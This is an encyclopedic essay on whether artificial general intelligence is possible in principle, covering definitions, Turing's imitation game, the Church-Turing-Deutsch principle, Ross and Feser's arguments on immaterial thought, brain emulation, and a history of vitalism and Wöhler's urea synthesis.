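# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, and the comparison with vitalism

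## What is claimed when machine thought is called possible or impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and perform the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Philosophers, mathematicians, biologists and cognitive scientists disagree over whether such a machine is possible in principle, meaning that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, regardless of cost or time. Someone can believe that AGI is possible in principle and still doubt that anyone will ever build it. The disagreement is also hard to define because people who say that machines cannot think often mean different things by "machine", "think" and "cannot".

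### What counts as general intelligence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explain generality by comparing animals with humans. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, and neither can learn to do what the other does, but a human who watches them can learn both. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was similarly narrow and could not even play checkers. Generality is independent of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general, though barely articulate.

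The word "learn" in the definition matters, as an argument by the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu shows. In the online magazine The Hinternet (2025), he argued that AGI, which he took to be a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is impossible. One such task is speaking Karakalpak, the language of about 870,000 people in and around one province of Uzbekistan. ChatGPT was bad at it in March 2025. Smith-Ruiu expected that to change within two years, but he thought the same problem would recur with more local and private forms of language. He imagined a village that speaks a variety of Karakalpak nobody has named or written down, twin boys who call cows "bows" to see how their mother reacts, and two lovers who say "cleepy" for "sleepy", a word only they understand. No machine could already know all of this.

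This argument shows that no machine can perform every human task. It shows equally that no person can, since nobody speaks every dialect or knows every couple's private words. General intelligence therefore shouldn't be defined as the ability to perform every human task, because no human would meet that definition.

After readers pushed back, Smith-Ruiu corrected himself in a second piece in The Hinternet. He now thought that AGI's defenders never mean a system that can already do everything, and that they would do better to speak of one "capable in principle of learning to perform any intellectual task" that a human could. Such a machine need not already know Karakalpak, but on first meeting the language it must be able to work out the sounds and grammar and learn to converse, as a human linguist might. The argument from secret dialects then fails, because anyone let into the secret can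 learn the dialect. He still complained that the twins' game is hardly an intellectual task at all, and that talk of AGI makes it easy to forget how much of human life is like the game. That complaint is compatible with AGI being possible.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the many published definitions by the same distinction, between machines that can do tasks and machines that can learn to do them, and then by scope, from anything at all down to the important things that humans do. They would rather drop the term. They argue that humans are not general, since even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary modern program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk reply that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable,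 given enough time, memory and data. Neither view is an argument against the possibility of a machine with a human range of abilities, and if that range is narrower than people think, such a machine would have fewer abilities to match.

Whether AGI already exists also depends on its definition. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divide that into ten abilities, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, and this score matters more than the total to anyone who defines AGI by learning.

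OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It does cite evidence on learning from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a program in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so that it must infer the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the set-up preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers caution that even a full score would not prove AGI.

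### Thinking, performing and feeling

A convincing case that Astra or a successor is an AGI would settle whether a machine can perform as people do, but some philosophers would still question whether it thinks. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin brought up the old example of a look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. A device that only consulted the table could handle any task at a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table might be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers its size irrelevant. If an unintelligent device can produce the right outputs, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces them.

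Sapience, the capacity to think, reason and understand, is different from conscious experience. A state is a conscious experience if there is something it is like to be in it. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Bostrom and Yudkowsky report a common view that many animals have experience but only humans have sapience. A machine that reasons well but feels nothing is at least easy to describe. Goldfeder and colleagues leave experience out of their survey of definitions because, they say, nobody has a test for it.

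Some philosophers think intelligence cannot be separated from conscious experience, because real understanding requires experience. They may be right, but the claim needs an argument. Without one, a proof that no machine could feel pain would not show that AGI is impossible, since AGI concerns what a machine can learn and do.

### Four meanings of "impossible"

People use "cannot" for different kinds of obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with examples: no bachelor can be married, nothing can travel faster than light, and nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour. "AGI is impossible" can likewise mean at least four different things.

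One claim is that a thinking machine is a contradiction, like a square circle. No technology or change in the laws of physics could produce a square circle, because the description contradicts itself. A person who defines "machine" as something that lacks thought can easily make this claim about AGI, but it is just as easy to avoid, because the question returns once the device is called something else.

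A perpetual motion machine is impossible for a different reason. Its description contains no contradiction, and inventors have drawn detailed plans for such machines, but any that worked would violate the conservation of energy. Someone who claims that AGI is impossible in this sense has to name a physical law that a thinking machine would break but that brains evidently do not.

A thing can also exist, or be capable of existing, even though no method will find it. A lost password of thirty random characters takes seconds to type, yet nobody guessing at it could expect to succeed before the last stars burn out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone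 to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict a new one. Since observers can see what a short program does and still be unable to work out its rule, it is not paradoxical to suppose that a program for general intelligence exists among all possible programs and that no one could ever find it.

People cannot fly to New York in under an hour because no one has built a plane that fast. Claims of this kind become false once someone builds the missing technology.

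To say that AGI is impossible in principle is to say that it is contradictory or would break a law of nature. Someone who thinks only that the program can't be found, or that the work will take five hundred years, accepts that AGI is possible in principle, even if their article is headlined "AGI is impossible". Campero and colleagues find the same confusion in arguments about machine consciousness, where a single label can cover both claims of strict impossibility and claims of serious practical difficulty.

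### Turing machines and computability

Arguments on both sides rely on the Turing machine, an imaginary device defined mathematically in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that each hold one symbol. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states and is reading one cell. A fixed table of rules determines, for each combination of state and symbol, what the machine writes in the cell, which way it moves, and which state it enters next.

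A very small machine, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, needs two states and a blank tape:

| State | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | one cell right | B |
| B | 1 | one cell right | A |

The machine starts in state A, where it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. There it writes 1, moves right and returns to A, so the tape fills with 010101 without end. With a longer table of instructions, a machine can add numbers, sort lists or play chess, and every step is still of this kind.

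A table of rules is a string of symbols, so a person can write it on a tape. Turing saw that one machine could therefore do the work of all the others. This universal machine reads a tape that holds any other machine's table, looks up the row for that machine's current state, carries out the instruction, and looks up the next row. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary digital computer is a universal machine, which is why the same laptop can edit photographs and play chess without any change to its parts. Turing wrote that all digital computers are "in a sense equivalent", if one ignores speed and storage.

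Something is computable if a Turing machine could work it out by a step-by-step procedure. The idea does not depend on Turing's particular definition. The logician Alonzo Church had defined calculation differently, Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions, and later definitions cover them as well. But some problems are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every machine description it is given, whether the machine described will ever output "Yes". So the statement that human thinking is computable is a substantive claim that could be false.

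Computability also concerns only which answers go with which inputs. Two programs that sort lists by different methods can compute the same function. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that the method matters will want to know more than that the answers are computable.

### The imitation game

Turing's 1950 paper begins with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that settling it by looking at how people use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, and he replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another, and they communicate by typed messages. The interrogator has to find out which of the two is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper Turing gives the woman's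 part to a man, and in the usual modern version the two players are a machine and a human being.

Typing hides looks and voices, which have nothing to do with thought, and leaves the interrogator free to ask about sonnets, sums or chess. Turing admitted that the game is hard on machines, since one might think in a way quite unlike a person and be identified for that reason. A failure therefore proves little, but he answered that nobody need worry about this if some machine plays well. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", which is a question about possibility in principle, not about the computers of 1950. Separately, he forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no better than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

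Turing then replied to nine objections. The theological objection ties thinking to an immortal soul. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope they cannot exist. The mathematical objection draws on theorems about the limits of formal systems. The fourth is the argument from consciousness, and the fifth is a group of arguments from various disabilities, such as the inability to fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Lady Lovelace's objection is that a machine originates nothing. The last three are the arguments from continuity in the nervous system, from informality of behaviour (no rulebook covers everything a person might do) and from extrasensory perception. Turing conceded that there is a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone has to solve it before answering his question.

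### Machines in general and digital computers

Turing wanted to allow machines built by any technique, but biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and he did not want to count that as building a thinking machine. So he allowed only digital computers. He thought this restriction was minor, since a universal machine can mimic any other machine that moves in separate steps.

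The restriction to digital computers separates two claims that people confuse. "No digital computer can think" is about one kind of machine, whereas "No machine can think" covers everything that anyone could build, including analog devices, which work with smoothly varying quantities, and devices made from living tissue. Turing said that the nervous system does not move in separate steps, but he took seriously the possibility that the whole mind is mechanical. If it is, then mechanisms that think already exist, and the open question is which kinds people can make.

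Campero and colleagues describe positions that fit only one of the two claims. A person may hold that the mind is an analog computation that digital hardware can imitate but not carry out. Another may deny that computation makes a system conscious but allow that a digital computer with the right physical design could be conscious. Campero and colleagues are writing about consciousness, but someone could hold the same positions about thought. An analog machine that could learn what humans learn would be an AGI, so an argument against digital computers does not rule out AGI unless it also applies to everything else that people might build.

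Vitalists held that living things depend on something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry, and biologists gave the idea up as they learned to explain life without it. According to the vitalism analogy, people who say that no machine could ever think are making the same mistake about minds.

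## The argument that brains are physical and physics can be computed

The vitalism analogy is a reason to be suspicious of people who say that no machine could think, but it doesn't show that a machine could. The main argument for possibility starts from the fact that human beings already think. It has four premises:

1. Humans think, and they have the range of intellectual abilities that defines AGI.
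2. A physical system, the brain together with the rest of the body, does the thinking.
3. A universal computer can simulate any physical system of this kind.
4. A simulation that behaves as a human does has general intelligence.

If all four premises are true, a computer with the right program would be an AGI, so AGI is possible in principle. Hardly anyone disputes that humans think, but the other three are controversial.

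A shorter version of the argument does not mention computers. *Why no AGI?*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, says that if a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too. That is plausible if "machine" means anything people could build, including living tissue. A conclusion about digital computers also requires a claim about what they can simulate.

### What Deutsch proved and what he conjectured

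The claim comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Church and Turing had conjectured that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned this into a statement about physical objects, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle: a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if, under some program, the computer is indistinguishable from the system from outside, so that matching preparations and measurements give the same results with the same probabilities. "Finite means" requires that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step, under a rule that can be written down in full.

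Turing's own machine does not satisfy the principle in pre-quantum physics. There, a particle can be at any point on a continuous line, and there are more such points than finite strings of symbols to describe them, so a Turing machine can only approximate the particle's motion. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can be in combinations of 0 and 1. He proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with only a finite number of states that measurements could tell apart. His proof covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings, as every real object does.

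Deutsch had thus shown that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. He wrote that the question of whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists better understand the states and dynamics of the universe. He saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that could compute what no Turing machine can. In his view, even pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to permit objects that add. The principle is therefore empirical, like the conservation of energy, and physicists would give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

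Thirty years later, Nielsen (2015) reported in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* that nobody had derived the principle from the laws of physics, not even a modified version that asks for efficient simulation to any desired accuracy instead of perfect simulation. Physicists do not know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so they can't say whether a computer could simulate the evaporation of a black hole. John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate some simple relatives of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, but not the Standard Model itself. Nielsen added that quantum computers make simulation faster but don't enlarge the class of processes that computers can simulate in principle. An ordinary computer could do the same work, but often far too slowly to be practical.

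These gaps affect the argument only if thinking depends on the physics in them. The mathematician Roger Penrose believes it does, for reasons connected with Gödel's theorem. Deutsch says that he and most researchers in quantum computing find it implausible that the brain owes its unique abilities to quantum computation or to unknown physics.

By 2012 Deutsch was writing more confidently. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in abridged form, he wrote that "AGI must be possible" because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do. He was not claiming that it would come soon, and wrote in the same essay that six decades of AGI research had made no progress at all. The philosopher John Searle had objected that people always compare the mind to the latest technology, once steam engines and telegraphs and now computers.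 Deutsch replied that the universality of computation is not a metaphor, since it follows from the known laws of physics.

"Must" is stronger than the 1985 proof supports. Deutsch's proof concerns quantum theory, so it applies to brains only if quantum theory, or some other computable theory, describes everything in a brain that matters to thinking. A great deal of evidence supports that assumption, but it hasn't been proved. *Why no AGI?* also questions whether Deutsch proved as much as he later said, and argues that thinking may be as hard to define in physical terms as a vehicle or a game. No list of atomic positions defines either of those, since almost anything can serve as a vehicle. But an exact copy of a car is a vehicle, even if the person who made it can't define "vehicle". Likewise, the argument requires only a copy of a thinker, not a definition of thinking, so it doesn't help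 anyone write a thinking program from scratch.

### Whether a physical system does the thinking

Dualists deny that physical processes account for the whole mind. In the oldest version of dualism, a soul thinks and steers the body. If so, some events in the brain lack a sufficient physical cause, and a simulation that followed only physical laws would come to behave differently from the person it copied. Nobody has found such events. Even the existence of souls would not settle whether artificial general intelligence is possible, because God could give a soul to a machine, as Turing argued in reply to the theological objection.

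Many modern dualists argue from conscious experience instead. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, summarises two of their arguments. Frank Jackson argued that someone could know every physical fact about the brain and still not know what it is like to see red. David Chalmers argued that because there could be "zombies", physically identical to people but without experience, experience must be something beyond the physical facts. Neither argument counts against AGI. A zombie would write the same novels and prove the same theorems as its conscious twin, so anyone who accepts the zombie argument accepts that physical processes are enough for everything a person says and does.

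The philosopher James Ross argued from reasoning itself, which makes his argument more relevant to sapience. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), he claimed that formal thinking, such as adding or drawing a valid inference, is determinate, while no physical process is. He concluded that formal thinking cannot be wholly physical.

Here, a process is "determinate" if there is a fact about which function it carries out, and indeterminate if incompatible functions fit it equally well. This has nothing to do with cause and effect. Ross borrowed the example of "quus", a function invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. It gives the ordinary sum of two numbers when both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.

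| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose nobody has ever entered a number above 56 into a calculator. Everything it has done fits plus and quus equally well. Entering 68 and 57 would rule out this version of quus, but a philosopher can always define another with a threshold higher than any number the calculator will handle before it wears out. One of Ross's functions gives correct sums for 10<sup>40</sup> years and then answers that are one too high.

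According to Feser, who defends Ross and takes this point from Kripke, opening the calculator does not show what it is meant to compute either. If a chip fails and the display shows 5, the calculator has malfunctioned only if it was meant to add. Nothing in the chip determines what the calculator was meant to do, so anyone who wants to know has to ask the designer.

Ross thought that human beings are different. Someone who really adds two numbers is doing something that would give the right sum for any other pair. Ross argued that no one can consistently deny that people really add, because denying it requires a definite idea of adding. He concluded that machines, which add "the way puppets walk," only simulate addition.

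Peter Dillard disagreed in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). According to Feser, one of Dillard's objections is that Ross confuses what observers can know with what is the case. Dillard later added an analogy, which Feser (2017) recounts in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*. In mitosis, the ordinary form of cell division, each new nucleus gets an exact copy of the chromosomes. In "schmitosis", the same happens for some enormous number of divisions, after which the chromosomes come out entirely different. Any series of divisions that biologists observe fits both descriptions, yet nobody concludes that cell division is immaterial. Feser replies that the analogy fails because thoughts have meaning and cell division does not.

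Feser's answer narrows the disagreement. The calculator's circuits determine what it would display for 68 and 57, even if nobody ever enters those numbers, and a sufficiently detailed physical description would include the chip that is about to fail. So what the calculator would do is a physical fact. The circuits may not determine which answers are correct, because that depends on what the calculator is for. Ross and Feser have a case that physics alone does not supply standards of correctness, but a machine doesn't need to supply those standards itself to do someone's accounts.

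Kripke himself did not conclude that thought is immaterial. His sceptic asks what a person means by "plus" and finds that past behaviour, sensations and mental images leave that open too. Feser replies that concepts are not images. In his view, a concept is a sign that is nothing but its meaning, so there is no further question about how to interpret it. Kripke considered a similar proposal and rejected it because the state of meaning something by a word would remain "completely mysterious". Feser answered that a mystery is better than a contradiction.

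But the contradiction arises only for people who deny that thoughts have definite meanings. A physicalist can agree with Ross that people really add, and conclude that some physical states have definite meanings in a way nobody has yet explained. The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that meaning might depend on the brain together with its surroundings. Feser objects that a translator who knows the surroundings may still be unable to tell whether a foreign word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". This is a difficulty for physicalists, but calling a thought immaterial does not explain how it comes to mean one thing and not the other.

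Even if Ross is right, his argument shows little about whether AGI is possible. If immaterial thinking does not affect what people say and write, a simulated brain would say and write the same things without it. If it does, physics cannot fully account for the movements of tongues and hands, and physiologists should be able to find where the physical explanation fails. Ross accepted that machines get the same results as people, perhaps more reliably. A machine that simulated the rest of human reasoning as well as calculators simulate adding would meet the definition of AGI, though Ross would deny that it was thinking.

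### Whether anyone could simulate a brain

Some people who reject the possibility of AGI agree that the mind is physical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call their position a version of strict materialism, but argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model systems as complex as human beings. In October 2026 they replied to the argument from Deutsch's principle.

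They state the argument in terms of quantum mechanics. The brain is a finite physical system. The state of a closed system changes over a time *t* according to the operator

U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the energy of the system and the interactions among its parts, and ħ is a constant of nature. Applying *U* to the present state gives the state after time *t*. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any accuracy, so it can simulate a brain.

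Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics does not support it, because physicists have only incomplete models that mostly suit artificial or idealised situations. Their objection concerns what is possible in principle, since no amount of money or time would help if some process in the brain were beyond every possible computer. They are right that the principle is unproven, as Deutsch's paper and Nielsen's article both make clear, but the incompleteness of present models is weak evidence against it. Weather forecasters also work with incomplete models, and nobody infers from this that the air does something a computer could not calculate. To make the objection strong, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify a process in the brain that no computer could simulate, and they do not do so in this reply.

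Their objection about missing information is stronger. To use the formula, a programmer needs the Hamiltonian and the initial state. For a brain, this means describing about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the environment they continually exchange energy and information with. Nobody has such a description or any means of getting one. The problem goes beyond the number of particles, since measurement cannot in general reveal an object's complete quantum state, as Deutsch notes. Quantum theory may therefore prevent anyone from copying a particular person's brain down to the last particle.

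All this concerns practice, because a program can exist even if nobody can find it, like the lost password that takes seconds to type. Landgrebe and Smith say that they do not consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once someone knows them, and that their thesis is compatible with such systems being simulable in principle. But they also write that processes nobody can model "are not computable", which is confusing because a process is usually called computable if a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone can write it. By that standard, their main claim is that people will never obtain the program for AGI, although they word it as a claim that AGI is impossible.

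Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. The simulation would follow a single course of a non-ergodic process, one whose long-run average can differ from its average over all possible cases, so its past may be a poor guide to its future. This argument concerns forecasting, not whether a brain can be simulated in principle or in practice. People cannot predict an open environment either. They respond to it as it changes, and Landgrebe and Smith describe intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such processes without preparation. An exact simulation of a person, with a camera, a microphone and a pair of mechanical hands, would respond as that person does.

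### Copying the brain neuron by neuron

A simulation would not need to track 10<sup>26</sup> particles if a less detailed copy of the brain behaved like a person. Chalmers relied on this possibility in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. An emulation, in his argument, is a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would amount to human-level AI. He concluded that there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build it.

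This argument includes a forecast, and researchers who map brains are still far from fulfilling it. Without the forecast, it is an argument for possibility in principle, and it assumes less than Deutsch's principle does. It would still hold if no computer could simulate a black hole. It also does not require an exact copy of a brain. Small errors in an emulation would soon add up, so that it might order tea where the original person would have ordered coffee, but this would not make it less intelligent, because an AGI only has to act as some capable person might.

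The uncertain step is how much detail is enough. A thought experiment helps show what the answer depends on. Chalmers (1995) gave the best-known version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, and *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) traces the idea to earlier thought experiments by Pylyshyn, Savitt and Cuda. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip that does precisely the same job. Whenever incoming signals would have made the neuron fire, the chip sends the signal that the neuron would have sent. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals, so they respond as before, and the person goes on talking without a pause. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until only chips remain.

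If every chip does its neuron's job, the person's behaviour never changes. The final all-silicon brain can learn Karakalpak or prove a theorem if the original could. Someone who thinks that no machine could do these things therefore has to deny that such chips are possible. They could reasonably do so, since a neuron also releases chemicals, grows new connections and responds to hormones in the blood, and a chip would have to reproduce whichever of these activities affect thinking. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's view allows for laws of nature under which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials can have the necessary organisation. Nobody has stated such laws, and anyone who rejects the thought experiment on these grounds is making a claim about chemistry that experiments could test.

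Chalmers himself used the story to argue about conscious experience. If the all-silicon person felt nothing, experience would have had to disappear during the operation, either suddenly with the loss of a single neuron or gradually. In the gradual case, a rational person would sincerely report seeing bright red while seeing something much duller. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible and concluded that experience depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* calls this reasoning enticing but unsuccessful. The conclusion about behaviour does not depend on his argument, because the chips pass on the same signals whether or not the person feels anything.

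### Whether the simulation would be intelligent

A common reply is that a simulation is not the real thing. One reader of *Why no AGI?* commented that scientists simulate the water cycle without their computers getting wet, and that simulated stars do not glow. Ross made the same point with flight simulators, in which pilots receive real training without flying.

The reply is correct about water, but not about tasks whose result is information. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated chess player can beat a real opponent, because information is the same whether it comes from a simulation or from the original. Translating a letter, diagnosing a disease and finding a proof are tasks of this kind, and for physical tasks the simulation could control a robot. If AGI is defined by what a machine can learn and do, a simulation that learns and does the same things qualifies. Deutsch's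 principle does not answer the harder question of whether it would also understand or feel anything, because his definition of perfect simulation concerns only what observers can measure from outside. A program could meet that definition and work nothing like the original inside.

The most extreme program of this sort is a look-up table, and a calculation shows that one could in theory stand in for a brain. Deutsch cites a result by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein from 1981, which sets a limit on the number of distinguishable states that a region of space can have. The result rests on the theory of black holes, so Deutsch accepts it only on condition that the theory is sound. In the version that uses mass and radius, the greatest possible amount of information in bits is

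I = 2πcMR / (ħ ln 2)

where *c* is the speed of light, *M* the mass and *R* the radius of a sphere that encloses the object. A human brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms, and a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres has about the same volume. With these values, the top of the fraction is about 1.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> and the bottom about 7.3 × 10<sup>−35</sup>, so the brain holds at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. The version that Deutsch quotes uses surface area instead and gives a much higher limit for the same sphere, about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> bits, but that is still finite.

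If a brain has a finite number of distinguishable states and receives a finite number of distinguishable signals in any finite time, it can respond in only a finite number of ways. A finite table could therefore list its response to every possible series of signals over an hour or a lifetime. If chance plays a part, the table could list probabilities. Every finite table is computable, because a programmer could in theory write all of it into the rules of a Turing machine. This would be true even if Penrose were right that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate in general.

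Nobody could ever build the table. A brain with 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits has 2 to the power of that number of possible states, so the number of rows in a table with one row per state would be about 8 × 10<sup>41</sup> digits long. The number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10<sup>80</sup>, is 81 digits long. A much smaller table could cover one person, in one initial state, answering typed messages. If the messages total 10,000 keystrokes on a keyboard with 100 keys, that table needs 10<sup>20,000</sup> rows, which is still far too many to build. Filling in the rows would also require already knowing how the person would respond.

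So something can be "computable in principle" even if nobody could ever build it. This is true of the table, which would not fit in the universe, which nobody could fill in, and which hardly anyone would call intelligent. If that were the only kind of program that could match a human being, AGI would be possible in principle but not in practice. Real brains are better evidence than the table, because they prove that a thinking system can weigh about 1.5 kilograms and run on the power of a dim light bulb, though they don't prove that people can write a program for one.

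## What vitalism claimed and how biology gave it up

Vitalists denied that ordinary physics and chemistry explain even how a body digests food or grows, so they would have rejected the premise that a physical system does the thinking. They held several different beliefs, which scientists abandoned at different times and for different reasons, although popular histories often describe vitalism as one belief that one experiment overthrew.

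### Three claims about living bodies

LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, separates the claims that went under the name. Three of them concern the body:

1. Only living tissue can make organic chemicals, the compounds typical of plants and animals.
2. Only a special factor in living tissue can guide an egg's development into an adult.
3. Living bodies contain forces that occur nowhere else.

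People could accept one of these and reject another. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, quotes the German chemist Justus Liebig, who told a British audience in 1837 that chemists would probably learn to make many organic compounds artificially. Yet Liebig also believed that digestion needs a vital force to regulate its chemistry. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat thought that living bodies have forces of their own, comparable to those Newton discovered. According to LaPorte, both men thought that vital forces arise from the way matter is organised, so neither had a spirit in mind.

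The first people to call themselves vitalists, physicians connected with the University of Montpellier in the second half of the eighteenth century, were more moderate still. Wolfe argues in *Vitalism in early modern medical and philosophical thought* that later writers have misdescribed them. They did not posit a soul that directs the body and keeps the blood circulating, as the German professor of medicine Georg Ernst Stahl had done. Théophile de Bordeu wrote that a self-preserving force directs every living part, but he did not know whether this force belonged to matter itself or to combinations of matter, and said he could offer only metaphors. Paul-Joseph Barthez treated the "vital principle" as an unknown quantity, much as Newton had calculated the effects of gravity without saying what gravity is. Jean-Joseph Ménuret de Chambaud described the body as a collection of small living parts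 whose interactions make up the life of the whole, and the school's favourite image for this was a swarm of bees. The Montpellier physicians thought that those who treated the body as a pump or a clock had overlooked its organisation, and a modern biologist could agree with most of this.

### Wöhler's urea

The experiment described in popular histories concerns only the claim about organic chemicals. In 1824 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler treated cyanogen (a gas made of carbon and nitrogen) with ammonia in water. He obtained oxalic acid, which occurs in rhubarb, and white crystals that he couldn't identify. Four years later, in *On the Artificial Production of Urea*, he identified the crystals as urea, which chemists had previously obtained only from animals, chiefly from urine.

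Wöhler had been trying to make a salt called ammonium cyanate. He tried combining cyanic acid with ammonia, and also reacting silver cyanate with ammonium chloride. Both methods produced the same white crystals. Ammonium cyanate should release ammonia when mixed with an alkali and cyanic acid when mixed with an acid, but the crystals released neither. He then compared them with urea from urine and found that the two had the same composition.

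Memorial University's *The Wöhler Synthesis of Urea (1828)* explains what happened. Ammonium cyanate does form, but heat splits it into ammonia and cyanic acid, which recombine as urea:

NH<sub>4</sub>OCN → CO(NH<sub>2</sub>)<sub>2</sub>

Each side has one carbon, one oxygen, two nitrogen and four hydrogen atoms, and only their arrangement differs. Chemists now call such pairs isomers. Wöhler ran the experiment to see whether the same elements could combine in the same proportions to form two different substances, and he found a clear case.

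Wöhler wrote to Berzelius that he could make urea "without need of a kidney". Berzelius replied with congratulations and a joke about bedpans. According to Ramberg, Berzelius found it odd that a salt had turned into something quite unlike a salt, and he said nothing about vital forces. In 1837 Berzelius published a new edition of his textbook with a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry. The introduction described a vital force separate from all the properties of the inorganic elements, and it did not mention Wöhler's urea. Some scientists doubted that urea was truly organic. LaPorte attributes this doubt to Berzelius, but Ramberg, who quotes Berzelius's reply, attributes it to the physiologist Johannes Müller.

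Wöhler also pointed out in the same letter that chemists always started from something organic when they made cyanic acid and ammonia. His own cyanate came from animal horn, according to LaPorte, so a vitalist could say that some of the horn's vital power had survived into the urea. A critic of vitalism could reply that the chemist Carl Scheele had long before made cyanate and ammonia from mineral sources, but Wöhler's experiment alone did not answer the objection. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from purely inorganic materials. Other syntheses followed, and it became very hard to maintain that only living tissue could make organic compounds.

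Even a perfect synthesis would not have refuted the other two claims. Chemists of the time distinguished organic substances, such as urea, from organised bodies, such as dogs, so someone could accept that a chemist can make urea and still deny that chemistry explains how a dog grows a kidney.

Vitalists could also shift their claims from substances to processes. Decades after Wöhler's paper, Louis Pasteur argued that fermentation requires living organisms. In the fermentation he studied, living yeast did turn sugar into alcohol. But in 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out a juice that contained no living cells, and found that the juice fermented sugar too. The juice contained enzymes, proteins that speed up the reactions of fermentation and work outside the cell as well as inside it.

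### How the urea story became a myth

Ramberg traced how chemists came to remember 1828 as the year vitalism died. The earliest published version he cites is in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry, in volumes from 1843 and 1847. Kopp wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the distinction between organic and inorganic compounds, but did not claim that he had destroyed belief in a vital force. Kolbe, Wöhler's former student, included an expanded version in his 1854 textbook, and later textbooks followed it closely. Wöhler's obituaries in the 1880s spread the story further. In 1931 Bernard Jaffe's popular book *Crucibles* portrayed Wöhler as a crusader who tried repeatedly to refute vitalism until "the miracle happened".

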